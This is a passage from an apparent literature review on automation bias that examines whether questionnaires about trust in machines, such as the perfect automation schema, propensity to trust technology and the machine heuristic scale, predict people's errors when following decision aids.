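*Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021), a final report for the Air Force Research Laboratory, describes experiments on how people react when a partner breaks their trust. In each round of an investment game, the participant lent between $1 and $7 to a "runner", who collected boxes worth money in a virtual maze and then paid some of the money back. Some participants believed the runner was a person and others believed it was a robot, but its behaviour was prerecorded.

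The runner behaved well for a practice round and two real rounds, then returned only half of the participant's loan in the next two. The reason varied by group. An incompetent runner bumped into buildings and wandered into areas without boxes. A dishonest one collected plenty of boxes and kept most of the money. A selfish one went mainly for red boxes, whose value it did not have to share. These correspond to failures of ability, integrity and benevolence, which psychologists treat as the three grounds for thinking someone trustworthy.

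In an online version of the game, participants rated the runner as they played, and Alarcon tested whether scores on the schema questionnaire predicted how quickly the ratings fell. All-or-none thinkers came to see the robot as less benevolent after it let them down. This fits the 2015 finding that all-or-none thinking predicts a loss of trust after failure, and extends it to a robot that is more like a partner than a tool.

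The evidence is weaker than the summary suggests. A belief that imperfect machines are broken should mainly affect how competent people think the robot is. In the discussion, Alarcon writes that the schema predicted changes in both perceived ability and benevolence, but his results and abstract mention only benevolence. If he tested both parts of the questionnaire against all three kinds of rating, he had about a one-in-four chance of finding at least one significant result even if the schema predicted none of them.

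Ratings also did not match behaviour in the laboratory version of the game. After an incompetent performance, participants' opinion of the robot fell further than their opinion of a human runner who had done the same, yet they cut their loans to the two by similar amounts. In the online version, by contrast, participants' opinion of the human fell further on average. So a questionnaire that predicts opinions of a robot may not predict what people do with it.

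### No direct test against counted errors

No published study appears to relate either version of the scale to counted commission or omission errors. Researchers have instead kept using it to predict attitudes. In *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020) showed 316 online participants a two-minute video of a security robot with the authority and ability to harm people. They examined whether personality and the perfect automation schema predicted trust in the robot and the desire to see such robots in public and military use. Other researchers have used the schema to predict how acceptable people find systems that monitor an operator's physiology. Another team grouped people by how their trust changes while they work with automation that is right less than 70% of the time, and examined which personal traits predict each group. This study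 comes closer to the schema's central claim because it concerns reactions to failure, but it still measures trust.

In 2026, researchers at USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, reported a study of 17 military aviators who completed four sessions of a simulated flying task that required doing several jobs at once. They concluded that questionnaires about trust in automation were not enough to predict whether the aviators would use it. But with 17 people, a correlation must be almost 0.5 to reach statistical significance, so the study cannot rule out the moderate or weak links that a questionnaire might be expected to have.

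A direct test would not be difficult. People would complete the updated scale before they saw the aid, then answer each case themselves before seeing its advice. The aid would give wrong advice both before and after a failure that everyone notices, so that researchers could check the opposite predictions for the two parts of the scale. Many laboratories already run experiments in which an AI gives wrong advice, and adding the scale would take a few minutes per participant.

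### How common the schema is

Researchers often write as if most people hold the perfect automation schema. *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* (2024) states that people commonly assume a machine is perfect before they have seen it at work, and gives the example of ChatGPT users who trusted its answers and later found that it had invented references. But those users may never have thought about whether ChatGPT is perfect. They may have accepted the references because the authors, titles and journals looked plausible and checking them took effort.

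Questionnaire scores do not suggest that the belief is common. In the 2019 survey, the average was 2.65 for high expectations and 2.70 for all-or-none thinking, both below the neutral point of 3, while the average for propensity to trust was 3.92. These online workers generally trusted machines but, if anything, disagreed that machines are perfect. If the scores follow a bell curve, about three in ten people scored above neutral on high expectations, and only about one in six scored above neutral on both high expectations and all-or-none thinking.

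In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues tested the schema's claims about people on average. In an online experiment, participants judged simulated medical X-rays with help from a support agent. Each participant believed that the agent was either an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The agent's advice was perfect at first, then contained errors, then became perfect again.

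Participants trusted the human expert most, the AI less and the novice least, and rated their reliability in the same order. Trust fell after the errors and recovered when the advice improved, and participants were no less forgiving of the AI than of the humans. Neither half of the schema therefore held when the AI was compared with an expert. The researchers propose an "imperfect automation schema" instead. Rieger, Manzey and colleagues define it in *Imperfect Automation Schema* as trust in AI that stays below trust in human experts but falls and recovers in the same way.

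Participants did trust the AI more than an inexperienced human, so whether they believed in machine superiority depended on which humans they had in mind. The schema questionnaire doesn't account for this. Two people with the same score could differ in whether they would prefer the machine to a specialist, and that preference probably matters more than the score when a doctor is choosing between an AI's diagnosis and a colleague's. The result comes from one medical task, where people may have particular respect for experts, so it may not carry over to tasks people consider mechanical, such as arithmetic or searching a long list.

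These results also cast doubt on a common use of the schema, which is to explain why people underestimate imperfect aids. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) suggests that people expect flawless performance, so each error lowers their opinion of the aid more than it should. But people would also underestimate an aid if they started with low expectations and adjusted them too slowly. Either explanation would fit Skitka's students, who also underestimated their aid. Telling the two apart would require ratings from before the aid's first error.

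A questionnaire can predict errors even if few people hold the belief it measures, because a correlation depends on differences between people. But if the belief matters only at the extreme and few people reach it, its effect would be hard to detect. Suppose people who hold the schema, meaning they score above neutral on both parts of the questionnaire, make on average one more commission error out of six opportunities than everyone else, and the standard deviation within each group is two errors, as in Skitka's task. The correlation between holding the schema and making errors would be about 0.24 if half of people held it, but about 0.18 if only one in six did.

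## Propensity to trust technology and complacency potential

Propensity to trust technology is a stable tendency to trust machines before any experience with a particular one. It probably shapes people's early trust in a new decision aid, when they know little about the aid itself. Complacency potential is a related concept, measured with its own questionnaires. Researchers have compared scores on both with people's behaviour as well as their self-reports, so there is more evidence on behaviour here than for the perfect automation schema.

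### What the propensity questionnaires ask

Merritt's propensity scale (2011) has six statements, which people rate from 1 to 5. They include "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to" and the reverse-worded "for the most part I distrust machines". Hass gave the scale to 349 students for a psychology dissertation, *Can I Get a Second Opinion?* (2019). Each student's answers to the six statements agreed well with one another. The average score was 21.6 out of 30, or 3.6 per statement, which is mild agreement.

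As in the schema questionnaire, neither statement compares machines with people, so a nurse who trusts machines as readily as her colleagues could score high without thinking machines are better. The first statement also leaves room for a reason to stop trusting machines, which someone who believed automation was nearly perfect would hardly expect.

If people compare an aid with themselves, as Dzindolet and colleagues argue, a doctor who thinks she diagnoses far better than any software will overrule a diagnostic aid more often than a less confident colleague with the same propensity score. Propensity should therefore predict behaviour best when people have no strong view of their own, as when a layperson judges a medical image.

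Trust in machines is also only weakly related to trust in people. Hass's students completed a 25-statement questionnaire about trusting others, and their scores correlated at only 0.06 with Merritt's scale. In an online study with 669 participants, researchers measured propensity to trust people and propensity to trust automated technology separately, and the technology score was more strongly related to technology-related outcomes. Scores on the resulting scale were also reasonably stable when people answered it a second time, as expected if it measures a lasting trait.

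### Naming the machine

The word "technology" covers everything from a kettle to an autopilot, so two respondents may have different machines in mind. Research on attitudes suggests that a questionnaire predicts behaviour better when it names the specific thing the behaviour concerns. In 2019, Jessup and colleagues applied this idea to the existing Propensity to Trust in Technology scale by replacing "technology" with "automated agent".

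Fifty-five people played an investment game with NAO, a humanoid robot, and placed bets that showed how far they trusted it. They also completed the adapted scale, the original version and an older complacency questionnaire. The adapted scale was more reliable than the more generally worded ones, and it was the only one that predicted both how trustworthy people thought the robot was and how they bet.

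With 55 people, a correlation must be about 0.27 to reach statistical significance, so a scale that narrowly missed that threshold may have predicted almost as well as one that narrowly reached it. The result is still plausible, but making the wording more specific helps only up to a point. A questionnaire that named the NAO robot would probably predict the bets even better, but it would measure state trust, and people can hardly answer questions about a system they have not met. "Automated agent" may be about as specific as the wording can usefully get for identifying people who are likely to misuse an aid that nobody has used yet.

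### Stated trust

Propensity to trust technology predicts stated trust fairly consistently, at least at first. Merritt and Ilgen (2008) distinguished dispositional trust, which people bring with them, from history-based trust, which comes from experience with the machine. Their participants searched x-ray images of luggage for weapons with an automated aid. According to *Trusting Robocop*, a study of trust in an autonomous robot, dispositional trust mattered particularly early, before people had much basis for judging how trustworthy the automation was.

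*In Automation We Trust?* describes a 2016 experiment in which Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn gave 126 students conflicting advice from a machine and a person. The students had to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A computer map of past bomb sites and insurgent areas pointed to one route, and an intelligence officer in a video clip recommended another. Beforehand, the students had rated ten statements about their general trust, such as "I believe in human goodness".

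Students who scored one standard deviation higher on general trust reported 0.33 standard deviations more trust in the map and 0.50 more in the officer, after controlling for how risky and demanding they found the task. The scale measures beliefs about human goodness, so it would naturally predict trust in a human better. The results also suggest why a trust score may not predict whose advice a person takes. Trusting students trusted both sources more, but the map and the officer indicated different routes. If anything, these students should have leaned towards the officer. Pearson and colleagues analysed the trust ratings rather than the choice of route, and recommend that future experiments measure both trust and reliance.

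Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, used the adapted scale in the US Army study of 17 aviators. After each of four simulated flying sessions, the aviators rated their trust in the automation on a 12-statement checklist. Propensity predicted these ratings, with a coefficient of 1.38 and a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The report labels the coefficient β, which usually means a standardised effect, but 1.38 would be implausibly large for one. It is almost certainly a raw slope, meaning that each extra point of propensity went with 1.38 more points on the checklist, whose total can run from 12 to 84. The test statistic implies a correlation of roughly 0.5, though with so few people the true figure could be close to zero or much higher.

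### Use of the aid

The same aviators could hand any of four simultaneous tasks to the automation, and Ranes and colleagues recorded three kinds of behaviour. Delegation meant switching the automation on unprompted, compliance meant switching it on after a prompt, and reliance was how long it stayed on. Neither propensity nor state trust predicted any of the three. For propensity, the p-values were 0.74 for delegation, 0.72 for compliance and above 0.48 for reliance.

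Delegation depended much more clearly on the type of task. The aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 cases and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high, but they used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable.

The sample was small, and propensity to trust may also have had little room to affect the results, because nearly everyone handed over the resource management task whatever they thought of machines. Even a positive result would have been about use of automation rather than errors, because compliance in this study meant accepting an offer of help, and most of that help was good.

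Hass's second study was larger, with 244 students. Each looked at 100 photographs of skin blemishes, 48 of which showed cancer, and chose whether to diagnose each one or leave it to an automated aid. The correct answer then appeared on the screen. Hass set the aid to be right on 60 of the images because students in the first study had judged the same images correctly 59% of the time. Neither choice was obviously better, so personal inclination could influence the decision.

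The students handed over a little more than a third of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. When people differ this much, a questionnaire that captured their inclination to use machines should predict well how many images they hand over.

| Score | What it asks about | Correlation with use of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Trust part of a 1993 complacency questionnaire | Automation in particular situations | 0.16 |
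| Trust after five practice images | This aid | 0.14 |
| Interpersonal trust | Other people | 0.09 |
| Trust checklist | Automation in general | 0.06 |
| Eleven personality measures | Extraversion, desire for control and others | −0.09 to 0.08 |
| Trust after all 100 images | This aid | 0.62 |

Only the first two correlations and the last are statistically distinguishable from zero. Each of the first two accounts for less than 3% of the variation in use. Hass calls the rating after the practice images a propensity score, but its statements, such as "I believe the automation is a competent performer", are about the aid the students had just tried. The rating is therefore closer to state trust. Even so, it predicted use no better than the questionnaire about automation in other situations did.

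The 0.62 is high, but the students gave these ratings after they had finished the task, so their behaviour may have shaped their opinions, as it may have done for Skitka's students. The same problem affects Hass's explanation of the weak link between early trust and use, which is that early trust affects use through confidence in the aid and how much a student wants to master the task. Students also rated both of these afterwards, and a student who had made nearly all the diagnoses herself could well conclude that she had wanted to master the task.

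The 0.06 for the checklist may result from faulty measurement. In Hass's first study, the checklist correlated at 0.42 with the trust part of the complacency questionnaire. In the second, with students from the same university, the correlation was 0.00, and the average checklist score dropped from 55 to 43. The checklist mixes statements of trust with statements of distrust, so a difference in how the two studies scored the distrust statements could produce this pattern.

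Hass regards the students as somewhat resistant to the aid, since it was more accurate than the average unaided student on 56 of the 100 images. But on the images that students chose to judge themselves, they were right 67% of the time, more often than the aid. They may have kept the easier images or learned from the feedback, and either would be a good reason to use the aid less. In the first study, 84% of the students who had judged images alone said they would have used an automated aid if they had had one. The contrast with the second study suggests that once people can see an aid's mistakes, they hand over decisions less often than they said they would.

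Propensity to trust also did not predict reliance on AI assistance in two earlier studies that *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites. The paper instead asks people how much they trust the assistant at a given moment and compares their answers with what they do next. Its hypothesis is that high trust leads people to accept more wrong recommendations and low trust leads them to reject more correct ones.

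### Errors

If propensity to trust does affect errors, it could either increase or reduce them. The simplest expectation is that trusting people accept more advice of every kind, including wrong advice. But Lee and See link a high propensity to trust with a better understanding of when automation deserves trust. Perhaps people who distrust machines use them too seldom to learn where they fail. If so, trusting people would use aids more but make fewer errors for each wrong recommendation they receive.

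*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence. In the study, 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience each classified 24 sets of images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. In 569 cases, the dermatologist's first answer was right and the AI was wrong. The dermatologist switched to the AI's wrong answer in 82 of these cases (14.4%).

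Dermatologists with a higher propensity to trust technology reported more trust in the AI, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. The estimated effect of propensity on reliance through trust was small (0.024, 95% CI 0.008 to 0.042). Reliance included following both correct and incorrect advice, so the result doesn't show whether the more trusting dermatologists gave up more of their correct answers.

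The dermatologists relied on correct advice only a tenth of a standard deviation more than on incorrect advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they changed their answer in 139 of 1,384 cases. Their accuracy rose by one percentage point with the AI's help. In this group, someone with more trust in technology would have had more to gain than to lose, because cases where the AI's good advice could help were more than twice as common as cases where its bad advice could hurt.

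These figures also show why individual errors are hard to predict. The 223 dermatologists averaged about 2.6 cases each (569 in total) and fewer than 0.4 errors (82 in total), so at least 141 of them made none. Their error scores therefore barely distinguish those who are prone to such errors from those who were lucky with their cases, and even a good questionnaire would correlate only weakly with the scores.

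Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could check any other source, and a browser extension logged the addresses of the pages they opened.

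Participants' existing views, such as how much they already trusted chatbots, affected whether they checked an answer more than anything about the answer itself did. Some participants checked every time and others never did, which is the pattern a stable disposition would produce. These results also fit the view that trust measures work best when they name the specific technology, here chatbots.

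The link between less checking and more errors was less clear. Participants who consulted another AI system were more accurate, but those who searched the web were not, so someone who trusted chatbots and skipped the web search may have lost little accuracy. Participants who knew more about chatbots did better on the questions that the chatbot got wrong, so knowing how chatbots fail may protect people more than having a low opinion of them. Participants also agreed with more of the chatbot's wrong answers when it had a warm conversational style.

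Yazan and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people with higher baseline trust in automation accepted AI output with less scrutiny, while people with lower trust rejected correct information. If this is the usual pattern, propensity to trust mainly changes how much advice people accept, as with X and Y in the earlier example of three people and 100 cases.

### Complacency potential

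Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the first questionnaire for complacency potential in 1993. Its 12 scored statements are about automation, on topics such as having computer-aided surgery to remove a tumour and whether automated systems have made flying safer. Hass divides the statements into four groups (trust, reliance, safety and confidence) and uses only the trust group, arguing that the others measure different attitudes.

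Some of these statements come closer to a belief in machine superiority than Merritt's propensity scale does. Someone who agrees that automation has made flying safer, for example, thinks flights are safer with it than when pilots did more of the work. But this is a judgement about one industry, and a well-informed person could agree with it and still have a low opinion of diagnostic software.

The statements have less to do with complacency. A person could believe that automated systems have made flying safer and still think that pilots should watch them constantly. In the 2019 survey, Merritt and colleagues found that the old scale correlated moderately with their new scale for handing work to automation but not with their new scale for monitoring. The old scale was also almost unrelated to how closely people said they would watch. It seems to measure willingness to use automation, and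 researchers have often treated it as another measure of trust.

People who score high do not seem complacent either. In both of Hass's studies, students with higher scores on the trust part were more likely to believe that they control what happens in their lives (correlations of 0.20 and 0.25) and more confident that they can cope with difficulties (0.22 and 0.23). Hass had predicted the opposite, and suggests that choosing to use a machine may feel like exercising control rather than giving it up. If so, high scorers may use aids readily but still monitor them.

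The trust part's correlations with other questionnaires are unstable. Besides the drop from 0.42 to 0.00 in its correlation with the trust checklist, it correlated at −0.14 with trust in other people in Hass's first study and at 0.08 in the second. It had only three statements, so each answer strongly affects the score. A researcher comparing groups on these statements would have trouble telling a real difference in trust from a difference in how people feel about, say, surgery.

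The correlation of 0.16 between this score and use of the aid is still the strongest for any general questionnaire in Hass's task. A student who scored one standard deviation above average handed over about five more of the 100 images to the aid. The aid was wrong on 40% of images, so she would have received about two more wrong diagnoses from it. But students who judged images themselves were wrong on a third of them, so she would probably have got 1.7 of the five wrong anyway.

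Her extra trust therefore added about a third of a mistake per 100 images. Assuming the aid's mistakes were unrelated to her own, that trust would have caused about 1.3 errors and prevented about one. If the aid had been right 90% of the time, she would have gained more than one correct diagnosis, on balance, from the same five images. So a score that predicts more use of an aid can go with more mistakes or fewer, depending on how accurate the aid is compared with the person using it.

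Hass's task is also poorly suited to studying complacency, because the students had nothing to monitor. They either made the diagnosis themselves or handed it over, and in both cases they saw the right answer straight afterwards. Complacency arises when people have to monitor a machine while doing something else, as in Skitka's simulated flights, and it leads to omission errors. The 1993 scale should be tested against the number of failures people miss in tasks like that. Even then, its content would limit it, because people who are happy to hand work to a machine may still watch it closely.

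## The machine heuristic scale

The machine heuristic is the mental shortcut that machines do a task better than humans do, for example more accurately or objectively. Neither the schema questionnaire nor Merritt's propensity scale asks people to make this comparison. If people rely on an aid when they rate it above themselves, as Dzindolet and colleagues argue, a questionnaire about the machine heuristic should predict errors better than those two scales. Its predictions might still be wrong for people who think machines are better than most humans but not better than themselves.

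### A stored belief and a cue

S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Pennsylvania State University, introduced the machine heuristic in 2008 as part of a theory of how people judge what they see on a screen. Readers cannot check everything, so they use features of the page as hints about its quality. For example, if a label credits a computer with choosing the day's news stories, a reader may recall that computers have no political opinions and trust the selection more.

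For the machine heuristic to affect a person's judgment, she must already believe that computers are impartial, and something on the page, which Sundar calls a cue, must bring that belief to mind. A questionnaire can measure the belief, but it cannot show whether a cue will bring it to mind when she has a decision to make. Suppose two pharmacists agree equally strongly that computers are more accurate than people. One uses software that displays suggested doses in the same plain type as her colleagues' notes, and she never thinks about where a suggestion came from. The other sees a banner saying that an AI calculated the dose, and accepts it for that reason. They would get the same score on the questionnaire, even though only the second pharmacist applied the belief.

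The belief also has to seem relevant to the task. In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), Sundar and Jinyoung Kim defined the heuristic as a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI*, distinguished a positive machine heuristic, that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, from a negative one, that machines cannot make nuanced, subjective judgments. Someone who holds all of these beliefs might give a machine her card number because she thinks it is secure, let it add up her expenses because she thinks it is precise, and ignore its opinion of a job applicant. Only the belief about accuracy gives her a clear reason to follow wrong advice.

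The need for a cue affects how researchers should test the questionnaire. In an experiment where some people deal with a machine and others with a human, they can fit an equation of this form:

response = a + b × machine + c × belief + d × (machine × belief)

"Machine" is 1 if the source is a machine and 0 if it is human, and "belief" is the person's score in standard deviations from the average. The coefficient c is how much the belief matters when the source is human, and c + d is how much it matters when the source is a machine. If the belief works only when a machine brings it to mind, c should be near zero and d should be positive.

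Suppose the response is the percentage of people who accept a suggestion, and the coefficients have the invented values a = 40, b = 10, c = 0 and d = 10. Among people with an average level of the belief, 40% accept a suggestion from a human and 50% accept one from a machine. Among people one standard deviation above average, 40% accept a suggestion from a human and 60% accept one from a machine. Among people one standard deviation below average, 40% accept a suggestion from either source.

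In most experiments on decision aids, every participant gets advice from a machine, so researchers can measure only c + d. They can tell whether the questionnaire predicts errors, but not whether high scorers defer to machines in particular or would follow wrong advice from a colleague just as readily.

### How Yang and Sundar built the scale

Researchers used short sets of statements about the heuristic for years before Yang and Sundar developed a formal scale in *Machine heuristic* (2024), using three surveys with 1,129 participants in total. In the first, 270 people answered open-ended questions. Yang and Sundar drew on these answers and their own definition of the concept to write statements and descriptive labels, which 448 people rated in the second survey. They then used exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, to see how many separate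 beliefs the ratings reflected. In the third survey, they collected ratings from 411 people and used confirmatory factor analysis to test whether the same grouping fitted the new data.

The resulting scale has seven statements that reflect how strongly a person holds the heuristic, plus six sets of labels for machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Yang and Sundar treat the labels as components that form the belief, which changes how researchers should evaluate them.

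Most questionnaires assume that a belief causes the answers. The usual comparison is with general intelligence, since a more intelligent person tends to do better on every kind of reasoning test and the scores therefore rise together. Cheating on one test raises that score without making the person more intelligent. When a belief causes the answers, a high alpha is a good sign, and dropping one statement does little harm because the others measure the same thing.

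Components instead determine the construct they make up. Economists often describe social status as a combination of income, education and occupation. A pay rise increases a person's status without changing her education, so there is no reason to expect the components to rise together. A low alpha would not count against them, and dropping one would change the meaning of the total. If the machine heuristic is made up of components in this way, a person who comes to see machines as fairer comes to hold the heuristic more strongly as a result, even if her opinion of their expertise stays the same.

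Two people can therefore reach the same level of belief for different reasons. Suppose "expert" has a weight of 0.4 and "fair" a weight of 0.3 (both invented for this example). One nurse rates machines 5 for expertise and 2 for fairness on a seven-point scale, and another rates them 2 and 6. Both get 2.6. The first nurse seems more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis from an AI, and the second to accept an AI's poor ranking of patients on a waiting list because she assumes it is impartial. A researcher who wants to predict commission errors in diagnosis should probably look at the "expert" ratings separately.

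"Rigid" and "superfluous" sound like criticisms, so they may well count against the belief. But a person could see rigidity as a strength, since a machine that always applies the same rule cannot favour one person over another.

It is hard to establish from surveys whether the labels form the belief. Someone may call machines expert, efficient and fair because she already has a high opinion of them, in which case the belief causes the labels. The two accounts predict different responses to new information. If researchers convinced people that a machine was fair and ratings of its expertise also rose, that would suggest a general opinion lies behind both.

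The 2024 validation shows that the structure of the seven statements replicated in a second sample. This is an advantage over the schema questionnaire, which fitted its intended structure poorly in the 2019 survey. But all three studies were surveys in which no participant used a decision aid, so they provide no evidence on whether scores on the scale predict errors.

### Willingness to disclose

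Sundar and Kim gave the first well-known demonstration that people's endorsement of the heuristic matters. In their experiment, 160 people made airline reservations with either a machine agent or a human one, and they were more likely to reveal their credit card information to the machine. According to Penn State, Sundar explained that the type of agent made no difference to people who did not believe in the machine heuristic. We would expect this pattern if a cue triggers a belief people already hold.

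Sundar suggested that people trust a machine with private information because they think it will not gossip or try to use the information unlawfully. He also warned that the people who build and run the machine could exploit this trust.

However, disclosing a card number is a poor stand-in for an automation bias error such as accepting a mistaken diagnosis. The agent gives no advice that could be wrong, and a customer who wants a ticket has to pay somehow. The belief involved is also about motives, and a machine with no motives can still be inaccurate.

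### Credibility

Most later studies measure how credible people find information from a machine. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) report an online experiment in which 233 participants each saw a short tweet from the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. The claim in the tweet was accurate for some participants and inaccurate for others. People who endorsed an AI version of the machine heuristic more strongly rated the source as more credible and objective, and the claim as more accurate and less biased. Whether the source was human or AI made no significant difference in the full sample. A difference appeared only among people who endorsed the heuristic strongly, in analyses the researchers had not planned in advance.

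Jung and colleagues conclude that the heuristic still affects how people see information, but increasingly regardless of whether the source is human or AI. They call this the "evanishing effect", meaning that people notice the label but do not consistently prefer either source. If so, c in the equation is above zero, and high scorers may judge most sources favorably. As with the schema questionnaire, a tendency to agree with everything could also raise both their endorsement of the heuristic and their ratings.

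A strong link among people who saw the bot could produce the overall link even if there were none among people who saw the journalist, because the analysis pooled the two groups. This less surprising explanation also fits the difference among strong endorsers. With about 117 people per source, the study had limited power to tell the two explanations apart.

Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agency in Fact‐Checking*, measured the heuristic after people had seen the source. They recruited 506 adults in Beijing to read one of two social media posts, each promoting a conspiracy theory. One post blamed the aircraft's manufacturer for a plane crash in China, and the other claimed that Pfizer had mutated the Covid-19 virus for profit. Each post named a human or an AI journalist as its author and carried a label from a human or an AI fact-checker warning that it might contain unverified information.

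Participants then rated the fact-checker on four positive statements, including "is error free" and "has machine-like precision", and four negative ones, such as "lacks human intuition". They rated the author on the same eight statements. The alphas ranged from 0.80 to 0.84, which is good for four-statement scales.

These ratings are closer to state trust than to a stored belief, because people were rating a particular source they had just seen. This avoids the problem of a belief that never comes to mind, but the ratings cannot identify in advance who is likely to make errors. The wording also makes it hard to compare ratings of an AI and a human, since "machine-like precision" is true of an AI almost by definition but is a compliment when said of a human. The AI fact-checker averaged 3.49 out of 5 on the positive statements and the human one 2.98, and part of this gap may reflect description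 rather than praise.

Labelling the author as an AI raised positive and negative opinions at once, and the two had opposite effects on how credible people found the story.

| Opinion of the author | Effect of the AI label on the opinion | Link between the opinion and credibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (precise, accurate, objective) | +0.54 | +0.33 | +0.18 |
| Negative (mechanistic, lacks intuition) | +1.03 | −0.20 | −0.21 |

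Credibility was measured on a 1-to-7 scale, so both products are small, and they nearly cancel. Overall, the AI label made no significant difference to credibility. A study that measured only the positive statements would have reported that the machine heuristic makes people believe AI-written stories, and a study of only the negative statements would have reported the reverse. The same could happen with a decision aid if a doctor thinks it is precise but also that it misses her patient's context.

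Only the labels were randomly assigned, so the links between opinions and credibility are correlations between answers that people gave in one sitting. Two of the questions are also nearly the same, since someone who found the story accurate would naturally say that its author was accurate. The 0.33 association may therefore reflect the effect of people's opinions of the story on their opinions of the author, instead of the other way round.

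People's beliefs about humans also matter. In a study of AI moderation of online content, Molina and Sundar found that people who distrust other humans tend to be more positive about machines. Fear of AI, heavy technology use and political ideology also helped predict which heuristic people would use. In the Beijing experiment, the AI fact-checker's advantage on the positive statements was larger among people more inclined to believe in conspiracies, who tend to be suspicious of human intentions.

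This seems to conflict with Hass's result that trust in people was almost unrelated to propensity to trust machines. But the students in Hass's study rated machines without comparing them to humans, and the machine heuristic is about the gap between the two. A low opinion of humans widens that gap even if a person's opinion of machines is only average.

### Advice taking

Lan and colleagues studied how people respond to a fact-checker's warning, a simple form of advice. Participants rated three statements about their intentions to correct others, for example by commenting against such a story. The AI fact-checker raised positive opinions by 0.51 points, and each extra point was associated with intentions 0.29 points higher on a five-point scale, for an indirect effect of 0.15. Average intentions were almost the same overall, at 3.09 with the AI fact-checker and 3.06 with the human.

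One of the three statements was about searching for authoritative information to correct others. If a favourable view of machines made people stop looking things up, intentions on this item should fall, but the researchers combined it with the other two and the total rose. This rise is not evidence that the belief encourages checking, because people who had accepted the warning would mostly be looking for evidence to use against someone else, and may not have doubted the warning.

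Lan and colleagues also review earlier work in which readers did less to correct misinformation when an AI was visibly in use, apparently because they left the responsibility to it. The review links this to the negative heuristic in one place and the positive heuristic in another. The positive heuristic makes more sense as a cause of automation bias, since people have little reason to leave work to a machine they think is bad at it. The feeling that someone else is handling the problem, the third of Mosier and Skitka's explanations, could produce the same behaviour without any opinion of the machine.

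Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, compared fact-checks from a human, an AI and the two together in an experiment with 480 people. They treated the machine heuristic as an outcome, alongside perceived quality and attitudes, so their design can show which sources bring the belief to mind but not what the belief predicts.

### Errors

No published study appears to relate scores on Yang and Sundar's scale, or on the shorter sets of statements, to the number of commission or omission errors people make. The experiments come close to measuring these errors in different ways.

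| Study | What people saw | What the researchers measured | What an error count would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundar and Kim | A machine or human booking agent | Disclosure of card information | Advice that could be wrong |
| Jung and colleagues | An accurate or inaccurate tweet | Ratings of the source and the claim | Results for the inaccurate claims alone, and a decision based on them |
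| Lan and colleagues | A conspiracy story with a warning | Credibility and intention to correct others | Some wrong warnings, and false stories without a warning |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fact-checks from three kinds of source | The heuristic, perceived quality and attitudes | Something people do with the fact-check |

Jung and colleagues have the most useful design, because some of their participants saw a false claim from an AI. Believing that claim is at least the first half of a commission error. If the four groups were equal, about 58 people saw such a claim, so a correlation would have to be about 0.26 to reach statistical significance. Each person judged only one tweet, so the scores could hardly separate people prone to the error from people who happened to find that claim plausible.

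Fact-checking would be a good setting for studying omission errors. A reader who thinks an AI fact-checker is error free should conclude that any story without a warning is true. The Beijing experiment could not test this because every post had a warning. Researchers could instead show people a feed in which the AI flags most false stories but misses a few, and count how many of the missed ones each person believes. A second group would read the same feed without a fact-checker, to show how many false stories people believe anyway.

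It would be best to give the questionnaire several days before the task. Asking people just before the task whether machines are more accurate than humans could act as a cue and make the belief look more influential than it is in ordinary use. Asking afterwards lets the task shape the answers, as it probably did with Skitka's students.

People in laboratory experiments usually know that an AI is advising them, so the cue is strong and their beliefs about machines have a good chance of affecting their decisions. Clinicians may soon stop noticing that an alert comes from an AI. If AI sources are becoming as unremarkable as Jung and colleagues suggest, scores on the scale could predict errors in the laboratory but not at work.

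### Overlap with high expectations

The machine heuristic and high expectations questionnaires are closest where Lan and colleagues use the statement "is error free" and Merritt and colleagues use the statement that automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions. Someone who accepts one would find it hard to reject the other. The machine heuristic also covers objectivity and fairness, which the high expectations scale leaves out. The high expectations scale is about automation in general, while statements about a fact-checker someone has just seen concern only that fact-checker.

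No published study appears to have given the high expectations scale and the machine heuristic scale to the same people, so it is unclear whether the newer scale measures a separate belief or mostly repeats the older one. How much they overlap affects how much a second scale would improve prediction. If each score correlated at 0.15 with commission errors and the two correlated at 0.60 with each other, one scale would account for 2.3% of the variation in errors and both together for 2.8%. Reliably detecting that gain would take well over a thousand participants. If the two scores were unrelated, both together would account for 4.5%.

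The comparison with humans is the best reason to think the machine heuristic adds something. But a statement about "humans" doesn't specify novices or experts, and a person's answer may depend on which she has in mind, as with the X-ray judgments that Rieger, Kugler and colleagues studied.

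## Attitudes to AI and uncorrected AI mistakes

Nobody appears to have tested the schema scales or the machine heuristic scale against counts of automation bias errors. In several recent experiments, researchers counted how often people let an AI's mistakes stand, but asked them only broad questions about whether they like or trust AI. These results bear on beliefs in machine superiority only if a general attitude to AI is a fair substitute for those beliefs.

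### Annotators checking emission figures

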